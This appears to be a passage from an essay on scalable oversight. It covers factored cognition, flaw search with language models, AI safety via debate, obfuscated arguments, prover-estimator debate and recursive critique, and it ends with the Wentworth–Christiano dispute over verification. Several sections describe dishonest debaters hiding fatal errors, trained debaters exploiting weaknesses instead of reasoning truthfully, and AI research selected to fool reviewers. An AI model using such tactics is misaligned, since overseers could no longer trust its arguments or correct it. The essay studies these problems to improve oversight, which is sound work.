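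The lenient setting also rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. For six of these, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit in a small tree. For example, a reader may be able to tell from a whole paragraph that a critic likes a film, even when no single sentence makes it clear.

Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the trees, and they were told to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Other claims might well be harder to judge this way.

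### Searches that need a lot of context

The activists are a small example of a general objection to amplification that the forum user Vaniver raised with Christiano. In some searches, the searcher has to keep in mind the current idea, the ideas already tried, and the reasons for dropping them. Vaniver called this a "wide" state.

The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under certain constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers, so a new worker could take over after every step. Vaniver suspected that creative problems in science and engineering are harder to hand over. A scientist might spend a week understanding the work so far and leave before adding anything, and the replacement would have to spend a week reading too.

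A related difficulty comes up when helpers split the analysis of a board game, each following one line of play. This works if the lines are independent, but if a trap in one line also matters in another, the helpers need a way to tell each other about it.

Christiano answered that the state can be spread over many workers, though he conceded that nobody yet knew whether this works. A helper who needs something from another branch can have the whole branch run again as a subquestion. That is very slow, but the full tree is only an ideal for a model to imitate. Christiano thought that short-lived workers could share knowledge of calculus because it is formal, although someone had once offered it as an example of knowledge they could not share. He asked for examples from modern science that would be harder to pass around.

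The chain of hat rules supports Christiano, since its entire state is either "match" or "differ". But it works because someone knew which fact to pass on. In the film review, a helper who holds the passage about the college graduate could easily answer a question about the characters' ages, but somebody has to ask it. One remedy is to show each helper the claim and a single passage, and ask whether anything in the passage counts against the claim. For a review of 5,000 characters split into passages of 200, this takes 25 checks. If the ages became clear only from two passages together, checking every pair would take 300.

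Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, has described the problem with an analogy. You sit quietly through a team meeting until a colleague suggests something you tried last week that didn't work, and you speak up at once. Byrnes thinks that much of what people know is like this, and comes to mind only when something cues it. It's reasonable to assume that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, as long as seeing a file path reminds you of an exception. In factored cognition, you present your report and leave the meeting, so you aren't there to object when your colleague suggests the bad idea.

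I think this is the best of these objections for flaw search in particular, because people so often notice a flaw by being reminded of something. One could call everybody back for every idea. With 100 parts and 1,000 people, that would take 100,000 conversations, which is absurd for a company but perhaps not for copies of a language model. Even that wouldn't help if someone had to see the whole plan to be reminded.

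Harth points out in *Intuition* that one step in HCH can't be divided among people. Each person must still answer their own question after the answers from below come in, a step Harth calls "entirely internal to the human". In a flaw search, this is the step where someone who has received 100 reports of "no problem found" decides whether that is enough.

Harth has also argued that working out what to ask next may be most of the work, because good questions tend to come from the answers to earlier ones. In Harth's simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage. At 10%, 20 questions multiply understanding by about 7, and 200 questions by about 190 million. A helper with 15 minutes would never get to 200. Real understanding surely doesn't grow so smoothly, and written notes can pass on some of it. But the model explains why a few rounds of questions might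 be worth much less than one long investigation.

### Tests with language models

Researchers have since tried several ways of dividing the search with language models. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of checking a proof. A model can read the whole proof several times, focus on a few lines at a time, or start with the whole and then move on to halves and quarters. In all three, one reported error is enough to reject the proof, much as one weak step was enough to reject a claim tree.

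Repeatedly halving the solution worked best. Checking the whole solution, then its halves, then its quarters takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini caught 82% of the flawed ones this way, compared with about 66% in a single reading, a figure inferred from Huang and colleagues' scores. The share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

Part of that fall may not be real. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 solutions that the human graders had passed but GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained serious errors that the graders had missed, and only four of the rejections were baseless. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless. Rejecting a proof on any objection therefore works well only if the checker rarely objects without cause.

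Gemini 3 Pro worked on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, revising its proofs in response to a checker. It scored 22 of 42 points when the checker used halving and 17 when the checker read the whole proof twelve times per check. Halving also cost about a quarter less. Six problems are too few to establish whether halving is generally better than repeated full readings.

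*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, the tool that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints. OSVerify also splits a solution into halves and quarters, but it separates finding a flaw from confirming one. A model lists possible errors in each part, then judges each of them 16 times. OSVerify rejects the solution if it confirms even one error.

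Separating the task of finding errors from the task of confirming them helps because confirming is easier. When the model gpt-oss-120b scored whole solutions to research-level problems, it ranked a sound solution above a flawed one 68% of the time. When it scored specific alleged errors, it ranked a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the time.

Nie and colleagues then compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 full readings, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of sound solutions. OSVerify rejected 58% of the flawed solutions, and the vote rejected 36%. Like Ought, they set the thresholds on the test data, but this gave both methods the same advantage. Splitting the solutions into quarters was enough to get most of the gain. On another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

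But every check in OSVerify includes the full problem and solution, because Nie and colleagues wanted to avoid false alarms about pieces that look wrong only out of context. Since each check covers one part of the solution with all of the context available, OSVerify's success is not much evidence for the factored cognition hypothesis.

The instructions in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) are closer to what Ought had in mind. A main model splits a problem into self-contained questions for other models, which never see the whole problem. Each model gets one question, with any earlier answers needed to solve it, and returns only a final value. The main model accepts the value if a second, independent attempt agrees, or if it looks plausible, for example in its sign and units. These checks are good at catching errors within a step, but they can miss conflicts between steps. For the school trip,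 two models could agree that the coach has 50 seats and two more that there are 54 pupils, and the plan would still go ahead if no model was given the task of comparing the two numbers.

Dividing the search also leaves less time for each part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives conditions under which many local checks do better than one check of the whole in the same total time. An hour split equally among 100 parts gives each 36 seconds, and less time never makes a check more reliable. Division therefore helps only if the small checks are so much easier that their combined benefit outweighs the lost time. Thirty-six seconds is plenty for one line of a formal proof, but a judge of film reviews might need that long just to understand the claim.

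## Using critics and debate to find flaws

A judge who is short of time can also leave the whole search to a critic. If the critic reports that the plan for the school trip puts 54 pupils on a coach with 50 seats, the judge can confirm this from two lines and ignore the other 98. Christiano gave Wentworth a similar answer about security holes, and the model critics that Saunders and colleagues trained in 2022 helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

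The judge now depends on the critic, who may be mistaken or dishonest. A second critic can criticise the first, but someone has to check the second critic too.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to find flaws in each other's arguments in front of a person.

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making brief statements, up to a limit.
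3. The judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a reason to change sides, so the debate should continue until one debater can't add anything that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

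The debate proposal rests on the hope that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

### A debate about counting primes

Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add small numbers and has time to test one number for primality. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and says how many primes each half contains, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

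| Disputed range | Alice's total | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could not avoid this once she had said seven, because her counts for the two halves must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. If she had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no winning choice.

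The complete tree for this question has 16 numbers at the bottom, and the debate followed one path through it. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

The same method works for long computations. PSPACE is the set of questions a computer can answer with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length, however many steps it takes. If a computation has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice states what the memory holds at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after 100 rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge can carry out. The memory is small enough for the judge to read, so a judge limited to fast algorithms can decide any PSPACE question if both debaters play perfectly.

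Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits the judge has to read. In one version, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more for its output and two inputs. For every question that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

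These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To pick the range 8–15, Bob had to know that it contains two primes, not three, and with 2¹⁰⁰ numbers he would have to count primes faster than anyone knows how to. The theorems therefore show that the judge needs very little insight, but they don't show how much the critic needs.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the debaters came close to perfect play. A program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and without the debaters it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won for 88.9% of the images. But the debaters could test 10,000 continuations on the program before each move, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. The liar did much better when it didn't have to name one.

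### Whether the judge can check the last statement

Harth describes an idealised debate that makes the judge's task explicit. The first debater gives an answer and an explanation, which is a list of statements that together imply the answer. The list includes the statement that the others imply the answer, so anyone who disputes the answer must dispute something on the list. The second debater points to one statement. The first debater either explains that statement in the same way or ends the debate, in which case the judge tries to verify it. The first debater wins only if the judge becomes confident that the statement is true, and being 80% sure is not enough.

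For example, the first debater might claim that there are infinitely many primes because any finite list of primes leaves one out. If the second debater disputes this, the first can multiply the listed primes together and add 1. For 2, 3 and 5 this gives 31. Dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. A judge who could not have verified the original claim can verify that the remainder is always 1.

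The second debater will steer the debate toward whatever the judge will find hardest to verify, so an honest answer wins only if it has an explanation in which the judge can verify every statement where the debate might end. Harth's judge is therefore the kind of evaluator who sends back anything unclear, and the drawback is that good proposals are lost too.

Harth was more optimistic about debate than about HCH, because a debater who already knows the answer can pick the clearest explanation, while a person in HCH has to find one. If an answer has a million possible explanations and only one is easy, a person with time to look at 100 chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. One reader was not convinced, arguing that a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ people could try far more explanations.

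Irving and colleagues worried about what a judge would have to check at the end of a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. In their example, Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6, and they continue until a single inference is left. Because Alice called it the *first* mistake, she has accepted everything before it and cannot keep moving her objection to earlier pages. The judge may still have to check an inference about "forgetful functors" without knowing what they are. That is possible if only the form of the inference matters, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether people would be good at it, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that merely looks logical.

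### Errors that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), the alignment researcher Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous words, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

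They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number much larger than the one Weis factored. Quick tests prove it is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks a suitable number X and makes two claims.

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range, as Bob did with the primes. The honest debater has to guess, and will almost certainly end up disputing a range that contains no factor.

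Noticing that the honest debater is guessing doesn't help the judge, because the dishonest debater can do the same by claiming that the proof behind the primality test contains an error somewhere and that nobody knows where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably isn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

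Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors. They were more concerned about their physics questions, which involved icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For all of these, it seemed possible to build dishonest arguments that a judge couldn't tell from honest ones.

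A dishonest debater asserts a series of related claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims will all be true only about once in 1,024 tries. The debater can therefore be almost sure that at least one claim is false and helps support the wrong answer, without knowing which one.

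A judge can't identify such an argument by its length alone. Honest arguments about the same questions ran to 20 or 30 statements even when only partly written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent statements each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%.

The original objection also applies to the critic, who can't find the flaw even though the judge could confirm it once it was found. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it takes many flaws to make it wrong. In complexity terms, if the debaters are limited to fast algorithms, we can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which have proofs that a fast algorithm can check with the help of random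 choices. MA is a long way below PSPACE. If we can check enough steps for a random search to expose the flaws, the debaters might as well write out their whole proofs and let a checker read them.

The problem matters most where the proposer relies on intuition. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, and the argument they give may have little to do with how they reached the conclusion. An extended version of *FindTheFlaws* adds that debate could reward the wrong answer in such cases. A language model may predict that one word is the most likely to come next in a text without being able to list the patterns behind that prediction. If another word is easier to defend, training by debate might teach the model to choose that word instead.

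### Estimating where the flaw might be

One response is to stop asking the critic to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a protocol in which Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely the answer is to be true.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
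3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she named, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction. In each round, she can also earn points for spotting that Bob's new estimates don't fit his previous one.

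Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying "too high", so Bob has rejected the argument without finding its flaw.

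But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion, yet each of his probabilities would be off by only 0.1, so an honest Alice would gain very little by exposing him. If she then split one subclaim into ten more, he could spread the error again, so that each new estimate was off by only 0.01. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in every round, but it works well only if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion.

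Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A chain of ten necessary claims has ρ = 10, because ten separate 10% risks can add up to certain failure. They give a more stable example, the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 600 of 900 studies do, 150 of those 600, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4.

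The difference is large over several rounds, because getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^*d* debates of *d* rounds. With three rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the chain and 64 for the drug studies.

In their main theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect a positive reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of splitting up the problem. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator with not too much more computing power can keep the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument that depends on every step being right, such as a long mathematical proof. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for the rest.

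The second part establishes only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, not performance on each one. It does not deal with systematic mistakes by the human judges, or with provers who hide information in the subclaims.

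The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but wrote in the discussion that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break a question into parts. That seems right, since Barnes and Christiano had already accepted that robust arguments are safe. The protocol specifies precisely what "robust" has to mean and provides a way to reject other arguments, but it still cannot establish a conclusion that has only fragile arguments.

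### Training debaters

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes what developers would need to argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. One requirement is a debate protocol without obfuscated arguments. Another is evidence that the system has not passed over strategies that would have earned it much more reward, because a theorem about the best strategies is of little use if training never finds them.

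Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator through debates on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, which is very small by current standards. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator learned after every round and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 rounds. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no useful information, instead of learning to reason truthfully.

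Guan and Hou argue that the models' size does not fully explain this, and that good incentives do not guarantee that training will produce the behavior they reward. Results from models this small are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, especially since the untrained estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The experiment does show that, in practice, training can fail to find an estimator even when one exists.

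Earlier experiments with other forms of debate were more encouraging. According to *FindTheFlaws*, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Most of these experiments measured only whether the judge's verdict was right, so a debater could have won with a bad objection to an answer that happened to be wrong.

### Critiquing a critique

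The hope behind all these schemes is that each level of criticism is easier to judge than the one below. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this on 32 graduates with five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. One group answered a question and explained their reasoning. A second group saw two of these answers, criticised them and chose an answer. A third group saw the answers and two of the critiques, criticised the critiques and chose an answer.

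People at each level were more accurate than those at the level below, but they also drew on more people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the top level with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Single answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
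| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

On average, critiquing the critiques was only 1.6 points more accurate than voting among ordinary critiques, a difference of one question out of 64. It was quicker than writing an ordinary critique in four of the five sets, by up to four minutes per question. So it seems somewhat easier, but most of the gain in accuracy came from the first round of criticism.

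Adding another level of criticism helped in the two sets where Wen and colleagues tried it. People answered four more questions correctly in English and two more in mathematics. But when AI models wrote the answers and critiques, and the questions were too hard for most of the participants, people were less accurate at the third level of criticism than at the second in three of the four combinations of subject and model. They still did far better than on their own. In the harder mathematics set, people answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without help and 68.8% after seeing two answers from the larger model, which was right 63.3% of the time.

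Models gained much less from criticising their own work. When Qwen2.5-14B, now an old model, had to choose between a right and a wrong answer it had written itself, it chose the right one 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right answer about 1% of the time. Adding more levels of critique barely improved either figure, so a flaw that every first-level critic misses will probably get past the higher-level critics too.

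Faulty reasoning is also hard to spot when a critic reaches the right conclusion. In one test in *FindTheFlaws*, models and expert programmers read arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the flaw in the argument in 40% of cases, and the programmers did so in 26%. Some failures may reflect ambiguity, since the programmers often disagreed with each other. But the best model's overall score was 77% across arguments that either reached the wrong verdict about a program or reached the right one through faulty reasoning. A critique seems to be much easier to judge when its conclusion is also wrong.

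### Flaws that nobody knows about

Debate can expose only what at least one debater knows or can find out. Christiano accepted a similar limit in 2018, in the conversation that became *Amplification Discussion Notes*. He required that the evaluator know of any harm known to the designing process, which is a weaker condition than finding every flaw. It is still hard to meet when the proposer works by intuition, because a proposer might recognise a dangerous design without having an argument that would show a judge the danger.

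Christiano argued that a harmful side effect is unlikely to earn a design a higher score if neither side knows about it. Suppose 1% of possible painkillers damage the liver, nobody knows this, and the damage is unrelated to how well a drug relieves pain. A search for the most effective painkiller then has a 1% chance of choosing a harmful one. A designer who knew about the damage and wanted to cause it could choose a harmful drug every time. Christiano called choosing a harmful painkiller by accident an honest mistake. He added that any advice that would help a human assistant avoid such mistakes would also help an AI system that shared our aims.

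Saunders raised a case that falls between the two. As a system that produces designs becomes more capable, it may learn that a kind of design scores well without yet understanding why. If the design works *because* of the harmful effect, as it would if the painkillers that damage the liver were also the strongest, the search will favour harmful designs even though nobody intends the harm or knows about it. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but thought none of the examples so far threatened human survival.

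An honest mistake can still be a serious one. SIKE's designers and the experts who reviewed it did not know that an attacker could recover its keys in an hour. If SIKE had already been in wide use, attackers could have read people's messages despite the designers' and reviewers' good intentions.

A commenter on the notes gave two reasons to expect worse from AI systems. First, errors might compound, with each one making the next harder to notice. Christiano hoped that a roughly aligned system would help people correct it before that happened. The commenter found this plausible but saw no strong reason to believe that the system would help, or that we could tell whether it was helping. Second, a system might build a successor with different aims before it was capable enough to realise that this required care. The original system would have made an honest mistake, but the successor might then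 deliberately cause harm.

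## Proposals with no fixed standard of correctness

Everyone agrees that liver damage counts against a painkiller, even before anyone finds that a particular drug causes it. Company plans, product designs and research programmes have no such agreed standard. People may disagree about whether something is a flaw, and nobody can list in advance all the ways such a proposal could turn out badly, so noticing a new kind of failure is itself a discovery.

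Wentworth thinks most of the things people buy have flaws of this kind. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives household examples, including a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator, and predicts that thorough research into any one of them would usually turn up defects that make life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these defects.

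### An air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth's main example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022) was the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon. It had 4.7 stars out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviews were one-star. The machine takes in air from the room, moves heat from one part of that air to the other, and blows the cooled part back into the room and the hot part out of the window through a hose.

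The air that goes out of the window has to be replaced, so warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps all over the house. A machine with a second hose avoids most of this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. The one-hose machine still cools the room, but less efficiently, and none of the reviews Wentworth saw mentioned the leak.

Christiano replied that the loss was only about 25–30%, and that the official efficiency ratings probably included it. Professional reviewers who knew about the leak often recommended one-hose machines anyway, because they are more convenient. Wentworth then read the US Department of Energy's rules. The rating combines two tests, both with the room at 80°F, and gives 80% of the weight to the one where it is 83°F outside. Leaking air hardly matters when it is only three degrees warmer than the room. The regulator knew about the flaw but chose test conditions that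 made it look small. Christiano agreed that the conditions were generous to one-hose machines but did not change the estimate.

Wentworth also ran an experiment, described in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), that compared a one-hose air conditioner with the same machine fitted with a second hose made of cardboard. Wentworth had announced beforehand that the measure would be how much cooler the room was than the air outside. Wentworth predicted that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50% and most likely by about 100%, and Christiano predicted 33–43%. The increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high.

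Both predictions and the measure were wrong. The room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms kept it cool. The table shows three ways to calculate the benefit from the same data, with the fan on high.

| What counts as cooling | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much cooler the room was than outdoors | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
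| The same, minus 13.1°F | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| How much cooler the room was than with the machine off | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

Wentworth preferred the last row, which fits the original guess, but warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis chosen after seeing the data. A commenter had calculated the figures in the middle row. They differ from those in the last row because the weather had cooled by the time Wentworth tested the room with the machine off.

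An engineer who had worked on consumer products objected that the one-hose machine had done its job, since it had cooled the room to about 66°F. Companies also have to think about box sizes, available parts and prices, and shoppers who want a two-hose machine can already buy one. Wentworth answered that a second hose adds at most $20 to a machine that costs $300–500.

I think the example supports a narrower claim than Wentworth draws from it. Noticing the leak takes some physics, but one sentence is enough to confirm it. The hard part was working out how much the leak matters, which took hours of reading, an experiment with a bad measure, and a view about what buyers want. Buyers can also leave the search to specialists. The *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review* (2026), for example, tells readers that the machine's single hose reduces its performance and efficiency but makes it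 more compact.

### What makes a refrigerator the best one

In the discussion of the 2024 post, Wentworth said that most real problems are outside NP, and gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best by one's own long-term values. Wentworth could not write a program to test whether a refrigerator meets that standard, even if the program could consult a perfect simulation of Wentworth's brain, because people's long-term values are not the same as what they say they want or what they choose. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help either, because Wentworth could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

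A commenter answered that this has nothing to do with complexity theory. Counting the assignments that make a logical formula true is computationally hard. Anyone can describe a method, trying them all, but it is very slow. For the refrigerator, nobody can describe any method, however slow. If Wentworth could write down a quick way to score each refrigerator, the problem would be easy, because a computer could score all of the few dozen models a shop sells.

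This seems right, and it means that the theorems about flaw search don't apply to the refrigerator in either direction. But it doesn't make the buyer's choice any easier. It doesn't help the manufacturer either, since nobody at the factory knows the buyer's long-term values. The example therefore shows that evaluation can be hard, but not that it is as hard as designing a good refrigerator.

Sometimes the standard is clear but the evidence is missing. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the worker who made the yellow connector doesn't know whether it was faulty, and finding out would be a large project.

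Other flaws take time to appear, and an evaluator who can't wait that long has to predict them. A commenter pointed out that anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable without knowing how to make one. Wentworth replied that a badly placed chair and screen can make your neck sore hours later, and that finding the cause takes some investigation. Another commenter, an engineer with 45 years' experience, listed technologies that looked good until people had used them for a long time, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil.

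### Knowing which questions to ask

Wentworth argues more generally that an evaluator needs expertise to know what to pay attention to. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020) gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That year, a dairy farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. The king could have paid for any treatment, but thousands of healers offered protection against smallpox and he had no way to tell which was right.

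Non-experts have done somewhat better in the past than this suggests. Doctors already knew how to protect people by giving them a mild case of smallpox itself. Catherine the Great had the procedure in 1768, and Louis XVI had it within weeks of his grandfather's death. Neither ruler needed to understand how it worked, because they could look at what had happened to other patients. Such evidence exists only when many people have already tried something and the results are easy to see.

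Software often comes without such evidence. Suppose a contractor sends you a large piece of code for an app. Wentworth says that writing down exactly what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, even if you know what you want. AI has since made proofs about code much easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what to prove. A security expert would also be suspicious of the assumptions behind the formal check.

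When asked for examples, Christiano gave several, including software. He argued that software is easier to judge than to write if you can use it and the programmer clearly explains what they did and why and writes good tests.

- It is much easier to see that general relativity explains what physicists observe than to invent general relativity.
- In theoretical computer science, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that they could never have had, even in areas that nobody has formalised yet.
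- In machine learning, a paper often contains too little information to judge the result, but other researchers can repeat the experiment or inspect the code.
- It is much easier to test a quantum computer than to build one.

Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy and of ideas for aligning AI, but admitted that the evidence there is less objective. Wentworth was not convinced, arguing that a non-programmer can see that a program works but may not think to ask whether other people will be able to understand and modify it. Wentworth added that when the main difficulty is knowing what to ask, the work is usually also hard to explain, so clear examples are rare.

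Christiano's examples from physics and computer science mostly involve people who already know the field. They show that evaluating an idea is easier than coming up with it, but not that an outsider can do it. Learning to evaluate also takes effort. Another participant in these debates estimated that cryptographers had spent about ten times as much effort learning how to recognise a good cipher as they then spent designing AES, a widely used cipher standard. Much of that effort went into discovering new kinds of attack. But the designers of AES needed this knowledge as much as its evaluators did, so it would be unfair to attribute the effort to evaluation alone.

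### Easier than generating, or easy

Wentworth's 2024 post presents, as a best guess, the view that Christiano believes verifying solutions is generally easy. Several readers said this misdescribed Christiano's view. One said that Christiano hires competently because he recognises how hard it is to verify whether someone is good at their job. Christiano did not reply to the post.

Rohin Shah distinguished most clearly between verification being easy and verification being easier than generation. He and Christiano claim the second, which can be true even if verification is very hard. Shah doesn't care much whether a refrigerator has flaws that buyers miss, unless designing a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

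In reply to a similar criticism, Wentworth argued that a comparison is not enough when a mistake could be fatal. If people's survival depends on a system having some property that nobody can verify, then nobody can safely delegate the work of making the system safe. Wentworth's candidates for such properties include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether its idea of a "human" will stay close to ours in new situations.

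Both sides seem right about different decisions. Suppose designing a refrigerator takes 10,000 hours, finding all its important flaws takes 100, and you have two hours to evaluate it. Evaluation is a hundred times easier than design, but you will still miss most of the flaws. Buying the refrigerator probably still makes sense, because you need one and the flaws are unlikely to be serious. But when a missed flaw could cause a catastrophe, it doesn't help that designing the system yourself would have taken even longer.

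Shah also argued for delegating on grounds that don't depend on verification being easy. Suppose people have built AI systems twice as capable as themselves and now have to align systems four times as capable. If the first systems are not aligned, people probably can't rescue the situation on their own. If they are aligned, their help improves the odds. The argument assumes that progress is gradual and that delegating to a badly aligned system does little extra harm. The second assumption seems doubtful, because such a system's work could persuade people to go ahead when they would otherwise have stopped.

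### Counting the documents that look good

Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposed this kind of delegation. People would build an AI system just good enough to help them find better alignment techniques, instead of solving alignment once and for all. Wentworth objected in the comments that developers who select for research that looks promising to human reviewers also select for research that fools them.

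Wentworth supports this with a counting argument about all possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals. Actually working is a further complicated condition on top of looking good, and in a space with so many possibilities, each such condition makes the number of remaining documents exponentially smaller. So nearly all the proposals that look good would not work.

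Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, only one promising document in about 10³⁰ works. More careful evaluation would reduce the number that look promising, perhaps to 2¹⁵⁰ if Christiano thought about each one for five years. That would still leave about 10¹⁵ promising documents for each one that works.

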